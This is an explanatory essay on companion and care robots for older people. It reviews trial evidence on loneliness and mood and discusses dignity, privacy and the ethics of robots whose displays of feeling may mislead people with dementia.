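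*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) pooled 19 studies with 1,083 older people and found that robots reduced loneliness, more in institutions than in people's own homes. The effect did not clearly differ between pet robots, humanoids and voice assistants. Because these types differ greatly in how much feeling they display, this is weak evidence against emotional expression as the main cause. But 19 studies are too few to detect modest differences between types, and some had no control group.

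A control group matters because people often volunteer when they feel low and then recover somewhat anyway. The review *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pooled changes in people's scores before and after they used talking software or robots. Depression scores fell by an average of 1.3 points out of 15, but before-and-after figures can't show how much of that drop the software or robots caused.

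Murayama and Takase list three earlier randomised trials on loneliness in care facilities, only one of which used a humanoid. In that trial, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested Pepper in long-term care homes and found no significant change in loneliness. Kim and Jeon report a large gain in emotional well-being, 1.14 standard deviations, for what appears to be the same trial. The plausible range is wide, from 0.23 to 2.04, as is typical of a very small study. Smaller pilots in Norway and Japan, which had no control group, found that residents enjoyed Pepper, but *Innovations in geriatric care* reports that the researchers in Japan thought its technology still needed major improvement.

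*Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* describes a Spanish trial by Valentí Soler and colleagues that comes closer to comparing emotional styles. In nursing homes, 30 people with dementia had therapy sessions with NAO, which speaks and gestures, and 33 had sessions with PARO, twice a week for three months. Another 38 formed a control group. Apathy fell more in both robot groups than in the control group. But delusions and scores on one memory test worsened with NAO, and irritability was higher with PARO. The team checked many scales, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Apathy fell with both robots even though they are so different, which suggests that an interesting activity mattered more than any particular way of expressing feeling.

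### Mango and Kiwi visit a care home

Averages don't show what people do with a robot or why some refuse it. For *It's always happy to see me*, Hung, Wong and colleagues (2025) took two LOVOTs, the warm wheeled robots with large eyes, to a private care home in British Columbia, Canada, and named them Mango and Kiwi. Over four weeks, 36 residents, nearly all of them over 80, met the robots in weekly group sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, with relatives and staff present. The researchers filmed the sessions, took notes and talked with the residents.

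They sorted what they saw into four themes, the first of which was joy. Ann, who has mild dementia and had largely stopped speaking, wanted to put her glasses on Mango. When she saw the result, she laughed until she cried.

The second was acceptance. Holly, who has mild cognitive impairment, sometimes found human faces confusing, but said of LOVOT, "The robot is clear. It is always happy to see me." Here the display of emotion does seem to matter. She liked its simplicity, which a robot that expressed boredom, doubt and mild disappointment would have lacked.

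The third was creativity. LOVOT coos but does not speak, so residents supplied its side of the conversation. One asked Kiwi whether it would like to meet her friend, heard a noise and took the noise as a yes. Another made a piece of dragonfly jewellery for Kiwi. The residents provided much of the feeling themselves, which may be why a switched-off seal still has some use.

Judy said she knew she mattered because LOVOT was always happy to see her, and added, "It remembers me." But the team had disabled the robot's cameras and internet connection to protect residents' privacy, so it probably could not tell residents apart.

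The fourth theme was "not for me". Residents who had frequent visitors did not consider themselves lonely and saw no need for a robot. Some had never liked pets, and some thought robots were for younger people. One could not walk and was afraid to pick up the 4.3-kilogram robot. Another said "Kiwi is too much", and one worried that it might tell other residents stories about her. Two people left after the first session.

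Hung and colleagues conclude that LOVOT brought people together rather than replacing human contact. It did so in these sessions, but they were designed as social gatherings. The team acknowledges that the presence of relatives, staff and visiting researchers may account for some of the enjoyment. The team had also planned to use questionnaires, but most residents could not answer them or did not want to.

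### Small robots at home

People who use a robot at home do so without such company. Zhao, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Robot in Home Care*, put KaKa, a 30-centimetre robot with a baby's face that speaks Cantonese, in the homes of 30 people in Hong Kong for six weeks. The participants were aged 51 to 88, and most were under 70. The robot logged every use, and these logs are better evidence of behaviour than a questionnaire.

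The 30 participants each used KaKa an average of 23.4 times a day, and 29 of them talked to it every day. However, about a third of the uses were calendar reminders about medicine, water or meals, which the researchers or the family had set up. Talking accounted for about half, or 11 uses a day. People played games, which the team had tailored to their abilities, less than once a week.

Conversation with the robot, KaKa, was most frequent in the first three weeks, dropped in weeks four and five and rose slightly in week six. It might have dropped further without the trained "robot ambassadors" who reminded participants every week to engage with the robot, visited when something went wrong and staffed a hotline. In interviews, participants described KaKa as a good listener that eased loneliness and low mood, but there was no control group, so the size of any relief is unknown.

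In *Exploring intergenerational interactions with tiny social robots*, Hung, Fu and colleagues tried two even smaller desktop robots, EMO and AIBI, which show faces on a screen and can connect to ChatGPT. Thirteen older adults and 13 university students played with them in a community centre, then discussed them, first separately and then together. The older adults talked mostly about pleasure. One described how her mother-in-law, who has dementia, dances with EMO. The students were more worried about maintenance and over-reliance, and one feared that the robot would become repetitive. Neither group lived with the robots for the study, so that fear remains untested. Both groups agreed that the robots gave old and young people something to do together, though ordinary games can do this too.

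The loneliness figures for ElliQ, a talking robot that resembles a lamp, come from its maker. An independent trial with a control group, like Murayama and Takase's, would provide stronger evidence than reports from any number of satisfied customers.

### Dislike, fading interest and staff time

Some older people, relatives and nurses dislike companion robots, and one robot does not suit everyone even within a single home. In a Japanese study that the LOVOT researchers cite, some residents found Pepper too loud while others found PARO dull. Staff in Danish nursing homes reported that LOVOT calmed some residents and overstimulated others. A pooled average hides these differences, because one resident's improvement and another's distress can average out to no effect.

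Trials also provide little evidence about what happens after the novelty wears off. Most trials in Kim and Jeon's review measured outcomes when the sessions ended, after 16 weeks at most, and only two of the 34 took place in the community or in people's homes. The reviewers found no study of sustained use that was rigorous enough to pool. Researchers usually take the robot away when a trial ends, so they don't learn whether staff would have kept using it. Staff might stop for practical reasons. PARO is expensive, and sharing its fur covering among several residents raises a risk of infection. LOVOT runs for 45 minutes and then needs 20 minutes to charge.

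Staff time is probably the largest hidden cost. Suppose a home wants to give 20 residents the Australian dose of three 15-minute sessions a week, or 60 sessions in total. If a carer needs five minutes per session to fetch, clean, hand over and collect the seal, that takes five hours of staff time a week. If the carer also stays for each session, it takes 20 hours, which is half of a full-time job. Kim and Jeon found the most consistent signs of benefit in the more expensive arrangement, where trained staff led sessions of 20 to 30 minutes two or three times a week for at least ten weeks.

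In that arrangement, a good part of the comfort may come from the carer. The Australian trial had no group in which someone sat with the resident for 15 minutes and talked, which is the comparison a manager with 20 spare hours most needs. Moyle and colleagues advise using PARO when staff are unavoidably busy, not to replace their time. A home that wants to try this could borrow a seal for three months, put a soft toy of similar size beside it, and keep a weekly tally of which one residents ask for.

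## Dignity: what it is and how a robot can protect or harm it

A robotic seal may calm a woman in a dementia unit, but her son may still wish he had not seen it in her lap. He would probably say it takes away her dignity. Dignity here means both a person's standing as someone who should be respected and her own sense of that standing. The seal may have changed neither, or it may have changed how the staff see her without her noticing.

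According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "dignity" mainly referred to rank or merit until about 1850, but in 1948 the Universal Declaration of Human Rights ascribed it to every human being. People still use both senses, saying that all care home residents have dignity and also that a bad home takes it away. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that medical ethics could drop the term, because respect for persons and their autonomy already covers it. But a man in the last stage of dementia has very little autonomy, and most people would still object if a carer left him half-dressed in a corridor.

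### Four kinds of dignity

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt distinguished four kinds of dignity in *The Varieties of Dignity* (2004), which came out of a European research project on older people. *Is Dignity Still Necessary in Health Care?* (Ferdynus, 2024) describes them in detail. A robot has far more influence over some of these kinds than over others.

| Kind | What it rests on | Can a person lose it? | What a robot could do |
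|---|---|---|---|
| Human worth | Being human | No | Nothing to the worth itself, though its owners may act as if it did not exist |
| Merit | Rank, office or reputation | Yes | Address the person respectfully or not |
| Moral stature | The person's own conduct | Yes, through bad conduct | Give or take away chances to act well |
| Identity | Integrity, autonomy, history and relationships | Yes, through other people, illness or age | A great deal |

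According to Nordenfelt, people can damage someone's dignity of identity by intruding on their private sphere, hurting them, insulting them, or preventing them from doing what they are entitled to do. A robot can roll into a bedroom uninvited, grip an arm too hard or block a door. It is less clear whether a robot can insult anyone. Amanda Sharkey, who has written about robots and dignity, suspects that how a robot addresses people may hardly matter to them, and that only the behaviour of other people does.

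*Dignity in the care of older adults living in nursing homes* (2023) suggests that in old age or illness, dignity of identity is probably the most important of the three kinds of dignity that people can lose. Nordenfelt bases it on facts about a person's integrity and autonomy, so he can say that someone can violate the dignity of an unconscious patient, who feels nothing. In *Exploring perceptions of dignity among older adults living in nursing homes* (2025), however, residents described dignity mainly as something they feel inside, although they also said that it depends on respect from others. A robot that films a woman while she sleeps harms her dignity on Nordenfelt's account, but on the residents' account it may not do so until she finds out.

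### What a robot lets a person do and be

Sharkey found such distinctions helpful, but thought the kinds overlapped too much to serve as a test for particular robots. In *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014) she turned to the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed as an account of justice. It asks what a person is able to do and to be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires at least a threshold level of each:

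- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely
- using the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- planning one's own life
- affiliation, which covers both living with others and having the social basis for self-respect
- contact with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

A capability is an opportunity, and people may choose not to take it up. In an example Nussbaum borrows from Sen, a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could decide to eat.

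Nussbaum's list of capabilities draws attention to benefits that discussions of respect can miss. An exoskeleton that helps a man reach the bus stop improves his mobility, and so his chances of seeing friends or going to a concert. PARO may give a withdrawn woman a chance to play, and something to talk about with the person next to her. The list also reveals conflicts between capabilities. A robot that stops a man with dementia from leaving the house at night restricts his freedom of movement, but it may also allow him to keep living at home. Nussbaum maintains that plenty of one capability cannot make up for too little of another, which does not help his family decide whether to use the robot. In later work she accepts that when people cannot secure every capability, they may give priority to one that makes many others possible, as mobility does, or to removing a harm that affects the rest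 of a person's life, as humiliation can.

A person's contentment does not show that a robot protects their dignity, because people who have had little for a long time often learn to want little. Sharkey's paper opens with an old woman who has had no human visitors for days and tells her robotic seal that it at least gives her life some meaning. She would probably rate the seal highly on an acceptance questionnaire, but under the capability approach her life still falls short because she has no real opportunity for human company.

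Sharkey admits that the capability approach has gaps. Privacy is not on Nussbaum's list, though reports on dignity in care seem to always mention it, so Sharkey has to derive it from the social basis for self-respect. The approach also barely covers how humiliation feels, and does not distinguish real from simulated company.

### Violation and neglect

Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, explain how a person can lose her dignity in one sense while keeping it in another. Her human worth makes demands on everyone around her, and these never weaken, however badly people treat her. But her own conduct, other people's behaviour and her living conditions can meet those demands to a greater or lesser degree. The paper concentrates on three demands: to protect her as a vulnerable being with needs, to respect her as someone who makes her own decisions, and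 to respect her as someone with thoughts and feelings of her own. Harming or obstructing her in these respects violates her dignity, and failing to give her the help she needs neglects it.

A robot probably cannot have duties. A clock cannot have them either, but it ought to keep time, and the clockmaker ought to make one that does. In the same way, a care robot ought not to bruise people or overrule them, and when it does, the people who made, sold, bought or set up the robot are to blame.

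Laitinen and colleagues distinguish violation from neglect, and a robot can avoid the first but still cause the second. Suppose a robot never drops a woman, never blocks her way and always brings her medicine on time. If she has no other care or company, nobody meets her need for contact, so she is neglected. Laitinen and colleagues consider this less serious if she has plenty of company outside her care, or if a nurse uses the robot while staying with her.

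Robots can also support a person's own agency. Laitinen and colleagues rely on a distinction between independence and autonomy. One resident in an earlier Finnish study could no longer move about by herself, but kept her closets in order by telling a visiting friend how to arrange them. She was still autonomous, though not independent, because she decided how it was done. A robot that took such instructions would let her do this when no one was visiting, without worrying about being a burden. A robot can also meet a person's wish to be useful by asking for help. The designers of Alice, the robot that the older Dutch women met at home, had it ask people for small favours, such as opening a window.

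### A robot or a stranger in the bathroom

One older woman in Mihailov and Wangmo's interviews would rather be bathed by a robot than by the various carers who do it now, because she is uncomfortable with so many people seeing her in such a vulnerable state. A relative in the same study said that this kind of shame lasts into advanced dementia, especially in men who have to be washed by women. The relative could imagine Pepper lathering a person's back in the shower, although Pepper is not built to wash anyone.

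Mihailov and Wangmo turn such remarks into an argument:

1. In intimate care, much of the shame comes from exposure to someone who can judge.
2. Robots do not judge.
3. So a robot can give intimate care without causing that shame.

Their argument relies partly on the view that "human" is both a description and an ideal. Judging one another by smell, looks and speech is human in the descriptive sense, but it falls well short of what people mean when they ask for human care. The argument also fits the idea of social dignity, which Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick*, define as a sense of dignity that changes with a person's experiences of other people. If other people threaten that sense of dignity, a machine may be a relief. In an experiment that Mihailov and Wangmo cite, participants disclosed more about a personal event to a faceless avatar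 than to one that looked human.

The robot may not judge, but if its camera sends pictures to an office, the woman is exposed to people again and cannot tell who they are. The premise about shame is only partly true, because some people are ashamed of needing help at all, whoever gives it. Mihailov and Wangmo also quote a 92-year-old woman in a nursing home who said that staff had taken her dignity because she had to wait for them to change her diapers. She was complaining about the delay rather than about being judged, so a robot might help her by being available.

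A nurse who bathes the woman without flinching shows her that someone has seen her body as it is now and still respects her. A robot cannot look down on her, which spares her contempt, but it cannot think well of her either. By Honneth's account of recognition, it therefore cannot give her this kind of acceptance.

The woman's complaint was about the number of carers, and a regular carer might solve that problem too. Sharkey mentions a Scottish case in which 106 different carers visited a man with dementia in the last year of his life. His widow said that this violated his right to dignity, and the problem could have been fixed without a robot. Sen's example of fasting and starving applies here. If the woman could have a carer she knows and still prefers the robot, the home should respect her choice. If her only alternative is whoever happens to be on shift, the robot may still be the better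 option, but her preference reflects the home's staffing more than the robot's merits.

Bertolini and Arian (2020), in *Do robots care?*, treat human dignity as an objective legal principle that can limit even what people may choose for themselves. They worry most about machines that simulate a relationship, and much less about those that carry out a task. For example, they regard a robotic feeding aid as empowering, as long as it does not leave the user isolated. They would probably allow the robotic bath on the same condition.

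Isolation is the most common objection to handing such tasks to robots. Mihailov and Wangmo reply that critics confuse reduced contact with emotional neglect. Evidence such as the suffering of children in Romanian orphanages shows that people need a certain amount of human contact, but not that every reduction harms them. This seems right, but nobody has worked out how much contact is enough, and in a busy care home, the wash may be the longest time anyone spends with a resident in a day. The loss is probably greatest in severe dementia, when touch may be a person's most effective way of communicating. A robotic bath therefore suits someone with a clear mind and many visitors better than the people who need the most help with washing.

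Another objection is that a machine would handle people like objects, but human carers sometimes do this too. In 2012 the BBC broadcast footage from a camera that a woman had hidden in her mother's room. It showed staff washing her mother without speaking to her, pulling her about roughly and slapping her. A robot would not lose its temper, but machines are still poor at detecting discomfort, whereas a good nurse notices when someone stiffens and changes her grip. A washing robot should at least announce each movement, wait for permission and stop when told to. How a robot holds people matters too. RIBA, a Japanese lifting robot with the face of a teddy bear, picks people up from a bed and carries them to a wheelchair. Sharkey points out that a robot that carries an adult like a baby can harm what the philosopher Doris Schroeder calls comportment dignity, the dignified bearing that others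 see. Someone who is safe and comfortable may still not want to be seen being carried this way.

None of the people in these interviews had been washed by a robot, so their answers are guesses about how it would feel.

### A doll for a retired judge

Suppose a council gives a talking doll to a retired judge, aged 84, whose mind is clear. The doll calls him Grandpa and asks him to pat its head. This looks like infantilisation, treating an adult as a child, for instance through toys, baby talk or a childish robot.

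Nordenfelt's account explains most of the offence. Although the judge no longer holds office, his reputation is part of his dignity of merit, and his history is part of his dignity of identity. The doll takes account of neither, since it greets a judge and a bus driver in the same words. There is less to object to under the capability approach, because the judge has gained an opportunity for play, which he can decline by putting the doll in a cupboard. On Laitinen and colleagues' account, how other people have treated him matters most. The council has shown what it thinks a man of 84 is like, and he cannot change its opinion by switching off the doll.

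Interviews suggest that people take a robot as a statement about themselves. For *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues visited and interviewed 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city. Each watched videos of about a minute showing three robots: ElliQ, a talking robot that resembles a lamp; Vector, a small roving vehicle with a cute voice; and Biscuit, a furry dog that responds to stroking. Vector drew most of the complaints about childishness. "I might need help, but I don't need that," said a 74-year-old woman, who called it a kids' toy. Most participants liked Biscuit, even though it looks far more like a stuffed animal than Vector does.

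Nobody compared ElliQ to a toy, but some found it patronising because it imitated a person. The woman who had rejected Vector liked the idea of ElliQ's help but thought the "humanizing" was ridiculous. Others objected to the pretence of affection, even in the dog, and some were offended on behalf of older people in general. An 82-year-old woman joked that anyone who found her talking to ElliQ or Vector would think she was losing her mind and that it was time for her to move on. She was partly serious, because she could lose her home if people thought her incapable.

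A robot can therefore offer help that a person wants and still be unacceptable because of what using it would imply about her. But reactions varied. One woman said she would buy a robot like ElliQ, and a lonely woman of 80 thought its chatter would break the silence of the day. The videos may also have influenced the answers. Biscuit appeared in a news story with older people who were enjoying it, while the film about Vector showed no older people. Everyone saw the robots in the same order, starting with ElliQ, so people may have liked Biscuit, the obedient dog, more because they had already seen a machine that gave unwanted advice.

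Caretakers may find a robot childish even when the older people it is meant for do not. *Understanding Older Adults' and Caretakers' Attitudes Toward Social Robots* (Çonka Banuş, Urgen and Afacan, 2026) reports a study in which 18 older adults and 12 caretakers in Türkiye saw pictures and videos of the robotic seal PARO, the robotic dog Aibo and the robot Pepper. The older adults spoke positively of all three. The caretakers were positive about Aibo and Pepper but negative about PARO, perhaps because it struck them as toy-like. The groups were small, and software classified the answers as positive or negative, so the study only hints that PARO can fail in a care home because it embarrasses the carers.

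The judge's case changes if he has dementia and cradles the doll contentedly. His daughter may find the sight unbearable, but taking the doll away to spare her feelings would deprive him of play and comfort. Sharkey raises the more practical concern that poorly trained staff who see him with it may come to respect him less. They might then start talking to him like a small child, which would damage his dignity of identity even if the doll had not. Staff can guard against this by using the name and title he prefers and giving him the doll only when he reaches for it. The doll's maker could also let the family change "Grandpa" to "Your Honour", though he might find that even sillier.

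### Tears in the nurses' report

Suppose a robot in a nursing home detects that a widow cries most evenings and tells the staff. On Nordenfelt's account, this intrudes into her private sphere even if she never learns of it. The capability approach reaches the same conclusion only through Sharkey's argument about self-respect. Laitinen and colleagues' account gives reasons both for and against telling the staff, because ignoring a resident who may be depressed would be neglect, but reporting her grief without asking her fails to respect her as someone with an inner life.

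In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) found disagreement about whether a robot should keep what residents tell it private. They held interviews and group discussions with 23 people connected with one nursing home: five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They asked about a robot that would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and walk there with them. One resident was convinced that the robot would keep anything he or she told it confidential. Carers generally agreed that such conversations should be private, but made an exception for information about residents' physical and psychological condition, which would include a report that a resident had been crying. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff are watching them through the robot.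 That would also reduce acceptance, since carers said that residents will not follow a robot they do not trust.

Privacy covered entry to a resident's room as well as information. One resident was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. Residents also expected the robot to address them formally. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage people to attend therapy, but all the groups agreed that it had to accept a refusal. Dignity is not among the 22 values in the study. It was neither one of the 14 printed on the cards that participants picked from nor one of the eight that emerged from their own answers. Participants talked about respect, privacy, courtesy and autonomy, which may be how people think of dignity when they discuss a particular machine.

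Design can sometimes ease the conflict between safety and dignity. In an earlier study that Zhong and Schmiedel describe, medical staff and carers disagreed about whether a robot should keep filming an older person in the bathroom, to detect falls, after the person had asked it to stop. The medical staff were more concerned about dignity, while the carers thought that watching was part of their duty. The researchers then developed software that analyses the position of the person's joints without storing the camera images.

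Tears are harder to handle, because the message itself is sensitive. The robot could ask the widow whether she would like someone to look in, and tell the staff only that she wants company. If she cannot answer, her family could decide in advance who should know. Asking her also protects her from the software's frequent mistakes. Laitinen and colleagues use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "epistemic injustice" for the bias that leads people to listen to someone less than she deserves, as when a shop assistant speaks to an older woman's companion instead of to her. A nurse who believes the sensor when the widow says she is fine does much the same.

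A robot can also protect dignity by reporting a person's feelings. Laitinen and colleagues mention research on a robot that would express emotions on behalf of people with Parkinson's disease, whose faces often do not show what they feel. The aim is to keep carers from thinking them cold. Such a robot would restore a means of expression that the illness has taken away, whereas other people's faces may already show more than they want to share.

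### A robot that mentions trembling hands

The warm robot in Besser and colleagues' tea-making video tells an older person that their hands are trembling a little and that there is no hurry. This remark fits the accounts of dignity fairly well. The robot notices a need and offers time without taking over the kettle, so it supports the person's agency and does not reduce what they can do. But on Nordenfelt's account, illness can itself damage dignity of identity, and someone who has been hiding a tremor may not want it mentioned, especially in front of a visitor.

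A robot that remarks on a person's trembling hands also loses the advantage that robots have in the bathroom. The woman in the Swiss study preferred a robot because she was uncomfortable with so many carers seeing her in a vulnerable state. She might feel just as exposed to a robot that commented on her hands. Making a robot more emotionally responsive can therefore make it less suitable for intimate tasks. Designers could have it respond to the tremor without mentioning it, for instance by filling the cup only halfway and slowing down. They could reserve spoken comments for people who have already brought the subject up.

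Besser and colleagues did not ask viewers about the remark, so its effect on anyone's sense of dignity is unknown.

### How rarely trials measure dignity

Researchers on care robots seldom measure dignity. In their large trial of PARO, Moyle and colleagues measured engagement, mood and agitation, and Murayama and Takase measured loneliness, well-being and depression. Coghlan and colleagues describe the discussion of robots and dignity as largely theoretical. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* suggests, without measuring the effect, that robots may support dignity indirectly by promoting safety, autonomy and access to information.

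Suitable questionnaires for measuring dignity exist. The Patient Dignity Inventory, which the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and his colleagues developed for people near the end of life, lists 25 possible problems, such as feeling like a burden to others. People rate each from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem), so totals run from 25 to 125, and lower is better. *Dignity Among Older Persons in Long-Term Care Institutions in Taiwan* (2026) reports an average of 37.2 on a Mandarin version. It cites an earlier Czech study of 470 older people at home or in hospital, which found averages between 43.9 and 52.8. The Hospitalized Older Adults' Dignity Scale is designed for hospital patients. Researchers have used it in Ghana and tested it in Iran, as *Psychometric properties of the Persian version of the hospitalized older adults' dignity scale* (2025) describes.

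The Taiwanese figures give an idea of how large a robot trial would have to be. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

The standard deviation in Taiwan was 8.75 points. With that much variation, a trial would need about 77 people in each group, or 154 in total, to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of four points. The 34 trials in Kim and Jeon's review averaged 73 participants each. The average score of 37 is also close to 25, the minimum and best possible score, so a robot has much more room to worsen the score than to improve it.

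These scales have other drawbacks. The inventory covers many parts of a person's life, including her illness, so 20 minutes a day with a robot may barely affect the total score. Many people in dementia units cannot fill it in. It also cannot detect a violation that the person is unaware of, such as a camera she has forgotten. A trial could also record how the robot treats people, including whether it asks before touching someone, which name it uses, and who can see its images. For a washing robot, researchers could count how often residents refuse a wash or pull away, and compare the robot with one familiar carer and with whoever is on shift.

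## When a display of feeling misleads

A robot can use the right name, ask before it touches anyone and keep its camera off, and still leave an older woman with a false idea of what it feels about her. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow raised this objection in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), a paper on robots in aged care, and much of the later debate answers it. They had other complaints about care robots, such as the loss of human contact, but this one concerns machines that people offer as company. Step by step, it runs:

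1. The comfort a companion robot gives depends on the person's belief that the robot cares about her.
2. That belief is false.
3. Comfort that rests on a false belief is no real benefit.
4. It is wrong to foster a false belief in someone for the sake of a benefit that isn't real.
5. So it is wrong to give people robots for this kind of comfort.

Premise 2 is reasonable to accept for the robots now on sale. Premise 3 is the main philosophical claim in the argument. A man might be sure that his friends admire him when in fact they mock him behind his back. He feels as happy as if they liked him, but most people would say that his life is going worse than he thinks, because he wanted friends and not just the feeling of having them. In an earlier paper on robot dogs, Robert Sparrow argued that people also have a weak duty to see the world as it is. An owner who willingly fools herself about her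 robot would then be doing something slightly wrong, even if nobody else fooled her.

### Enjoying a robot while knowing what it is

The usual objection to premise 1 is that people can enjoy a robot without believing anything false about it, just as audiences cry at films without thinking that anyone has died. Philosophers call this a willing suspension of disbelief. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025), a review of 26 studies, found it even among people with mild dementia, some of whom chose to treat PARO as a real seal while aware that it was a robot.

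The Sparrows could accept the point and still say that the robot offers a kind of theatre, which nobody should sell as companionship. That conclusion would be much milder than their original one and would leave plenty of room for robotic pets.

However, people who know that something is a robot can still have false beliefs about it. Judy, the Canadian care home resident who said that LOVOT remembered her, surely knew that it was a machine. If she meant the remark literally, her mistake was about what the machine had noticed. So "Do you know this is a robot?" is a poor test of whether someone is deceived. A better test is what the person does because of the robot. If someone stays at home because she thinks the robot would be sad without her, a false belief is affecting how she lives, even if she would tell an interviewer that it is a machine.

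### Pretending, lying and misleading without meaning to

A different objection to Premise 4 is that pretence is not lying. Unlike a liar, an actor playing a murderer does not want the audience to believe what he says. PARO's makers could say that their robot is closer to a puppet than to a lie.

Definitions of robotic deception differ. According to Wang and colleagues, the philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper think a robot deceives people only if its design explicitly misleads them and they take it for a real human or animal. By that definition, a talking doll rarely deceives a person with a clear mind. Andreas Matthias thinks a robot deceives if it suggests a mental or emotional ability it does not have, so any robot that says "I love you" would be deceptive.

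Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey reply to the objection about pretence by looking at the person deceived instead of the deceiver. People can form false beliefs without anyone intending to mislead them. If a fishmonger forgets to take down yesterday's "fresh today" sign, his customers go home with a false belief about the fish.

A shopkeeper who misleads customers unintentionally is less to blame than a cheat, so the Sharkeys' point does not by itself make robot designers wrongdoers. But he loses that excuse once a few customers have complained. Makers of robots for people with dementia have received reports for years that some users take the machines for living creatures, so they can foresee this even if they do not want it to happen. Pretence also requires both parties to know they are pretending, and a person in a dementia unit may have lost track of that.

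In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes signals that suggest a feeling the robot lacks from signals that hide an ability it has, and he worries more about the second kind. Hyodol gives reason to worry about both. It tells its users that it loves them, and it asks them every day about their mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep. According to *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025), guardians and local welfare centres can see the monitoring data through an app. The company says that users consent beforehand to sharing certain health-related recordings. But a woman who signed in January may still be confiding in her "grandchild" in June without thinking of the welfare worker. If she found out that the robot doesn't love her and that her data is shared, she might well mind the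 sharing more.

### What people with dementia take the robot to be

Wang and colleagues investigated whether people with dementia are deceived. Their 26 studies covered 558 people and 21 robots, most of them shaped like animals. Participants varied widely in what they thought the robot was.

| How the person seemed to see the robot | What the studies recorded |
|---|---|
| Alive | A resident described a robotic dog that did not respond as "dead, poor old sod". Three women "adopted" the same robotic cat on one day, each believing it was her own. |
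| Not alive | A resident said, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" |
| Changing from day to day | One person took the robotic cat JustoCat for a robot at some times and a real cat at others, influenced by its purring and breathing. |
| Both at once | A hospital patient told PARO "I love you" and, while scratching its tummy, remarked that its batteries were there and that it wasn't dead yet. |

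People whose views shift on whether a robot is real pose the hardest problem for the debate about deception, because most definitions of deception assume that a person either holds a false belief or does not. Carers in one study said that most residents understood that a robotic pet was not real, but often changed their minds when it moved.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, automatic thinking, which reacts to a purr or a pair of big eyes, from slow thinking, which checks the first impression. Everyone's fast thinking responds to a purring robot as if it were a cat, but dementia can weaken the slow check, by different amounts on different days. The team therefore argues that deception becomes a problem when the person has not chosen the make-believe. This is a sensible criterion, but it is hard to apply because an observer cannot easily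 tell whether someone is pretending.

That difficulty affects the evidence too, because the studies mostly report what researchers and carers thought a person meant. In one of them, a woman with severe dementia repeatedly touched the crotch of Hiro, a baby-shaped robot, and tried to undress it when it cried. A staff member thought she was checking its nappy, which is plausible, but nobody could ask her. Only 14 of the studies reported how severe the participants' dementia was, and those included just 22 people with severe dementia, the group most open to mistaken beliefs.

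### Comfort, relief and distress

Late dementia also raises doubt about whether comfort requires a belief. A woman who can no longer follow speech may relax with a warm, furry weight in her lap much as people relax with a hot-water bottle, without believing anything about it. The modest effect of a switched-off PARO in the large Australian trial fits this explanation. If it is correct, premise 1 is false in her case and the rest of the argument does not apply to her.

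When people do hold a false belief, this raises the question of whether the comfort they take from it has value. Human carers face the same question. Wang and colleagues retell the case of a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he began telling her that he was going shopping. She expected him back soon and felt less anxious. Her calm seems to have had some value even though he had misled her. The bioethicist Rebecca Dresser ranks such practices, from distracting a person or going along with her mistake up to an outright lie, which Dresser would allow only as a last resort to prevent harm.

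Premise 3 therefore seems right about some goods, such as friendship, since a person who only seems to have a friend lacks something. It seems wrong about others, such as relief from terror, which requires only that the terror stops. A care home could reasonably use a robot to calm a frightened resident but not record it as her social contact for the day.

The purpose matters as well. Tom Kitwood's list of harmful treatment in dementia care includes "treachery", which means using deception to distract, manipulate or control someone. In one study in the review, carers coaxed a person out of bed by saying that the robotic cat was waiting. That may be kinder than arguing, and the person may be glad to be up. But it is also convenient for the carers, who could use the same tactic to get the person into a bath they do not want.

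False beliefs about robots can also cause distress. The Sparrows' argument does not depend on this, but the distress should still concern people who are unmoved by that argument. Some people with dementia took a robotic cat's meowing as a request and became distressed because they could not work out how to meet it. One person who thought Hiro was hungry said, "I can't breastfeed him." Another screamed and searched for a robotic dog when staff took it away to clean it and change its battery.

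Designers can help by having a robot make reassuring sounds, such as purring, rather than cry for help that a person may be unable to give. Many of the robots in the review combine large eyes, rounded faces and pet or baby noises, which together are known to prompt caring behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that such features could amount to a "dark pattern", a design that bypasses people's judgement, and that keeping some visibly mechanical features might be a safeguard.

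### A doll that needs its grandmother

Most Hyodol users do not have severe dementia and know that it is a doll. Their attachment raises a different question, because the doll is scripted to ask them to look after it. When a user comes home, it says, "I waited for you all day", and then, "Next time you go out, please take me with you!" In TaiwanPlus's *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*, Kim Ji-hee, the head of the company, described the character as "a child who cannot survive without grandmother".

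Kim's reason, she told AFP for a report published in June 2026, was that many older Koreans spent their lives working to provide for their families and feel a deep emptiness when nobody needs them any more. The report describes Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old former hairdresser who raised her daughter alone after a difficult divorce. After major back surgery she became severely depressed and spent hours staring at the ceiling. She now has little contact with her daughter, who lives far away and is unwell. "When I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt," said Bang, who prefers the doll to people. Another user, Kim Young-bun, 79, said she used to have nobody to talk to all day, until her mouth felt stale.

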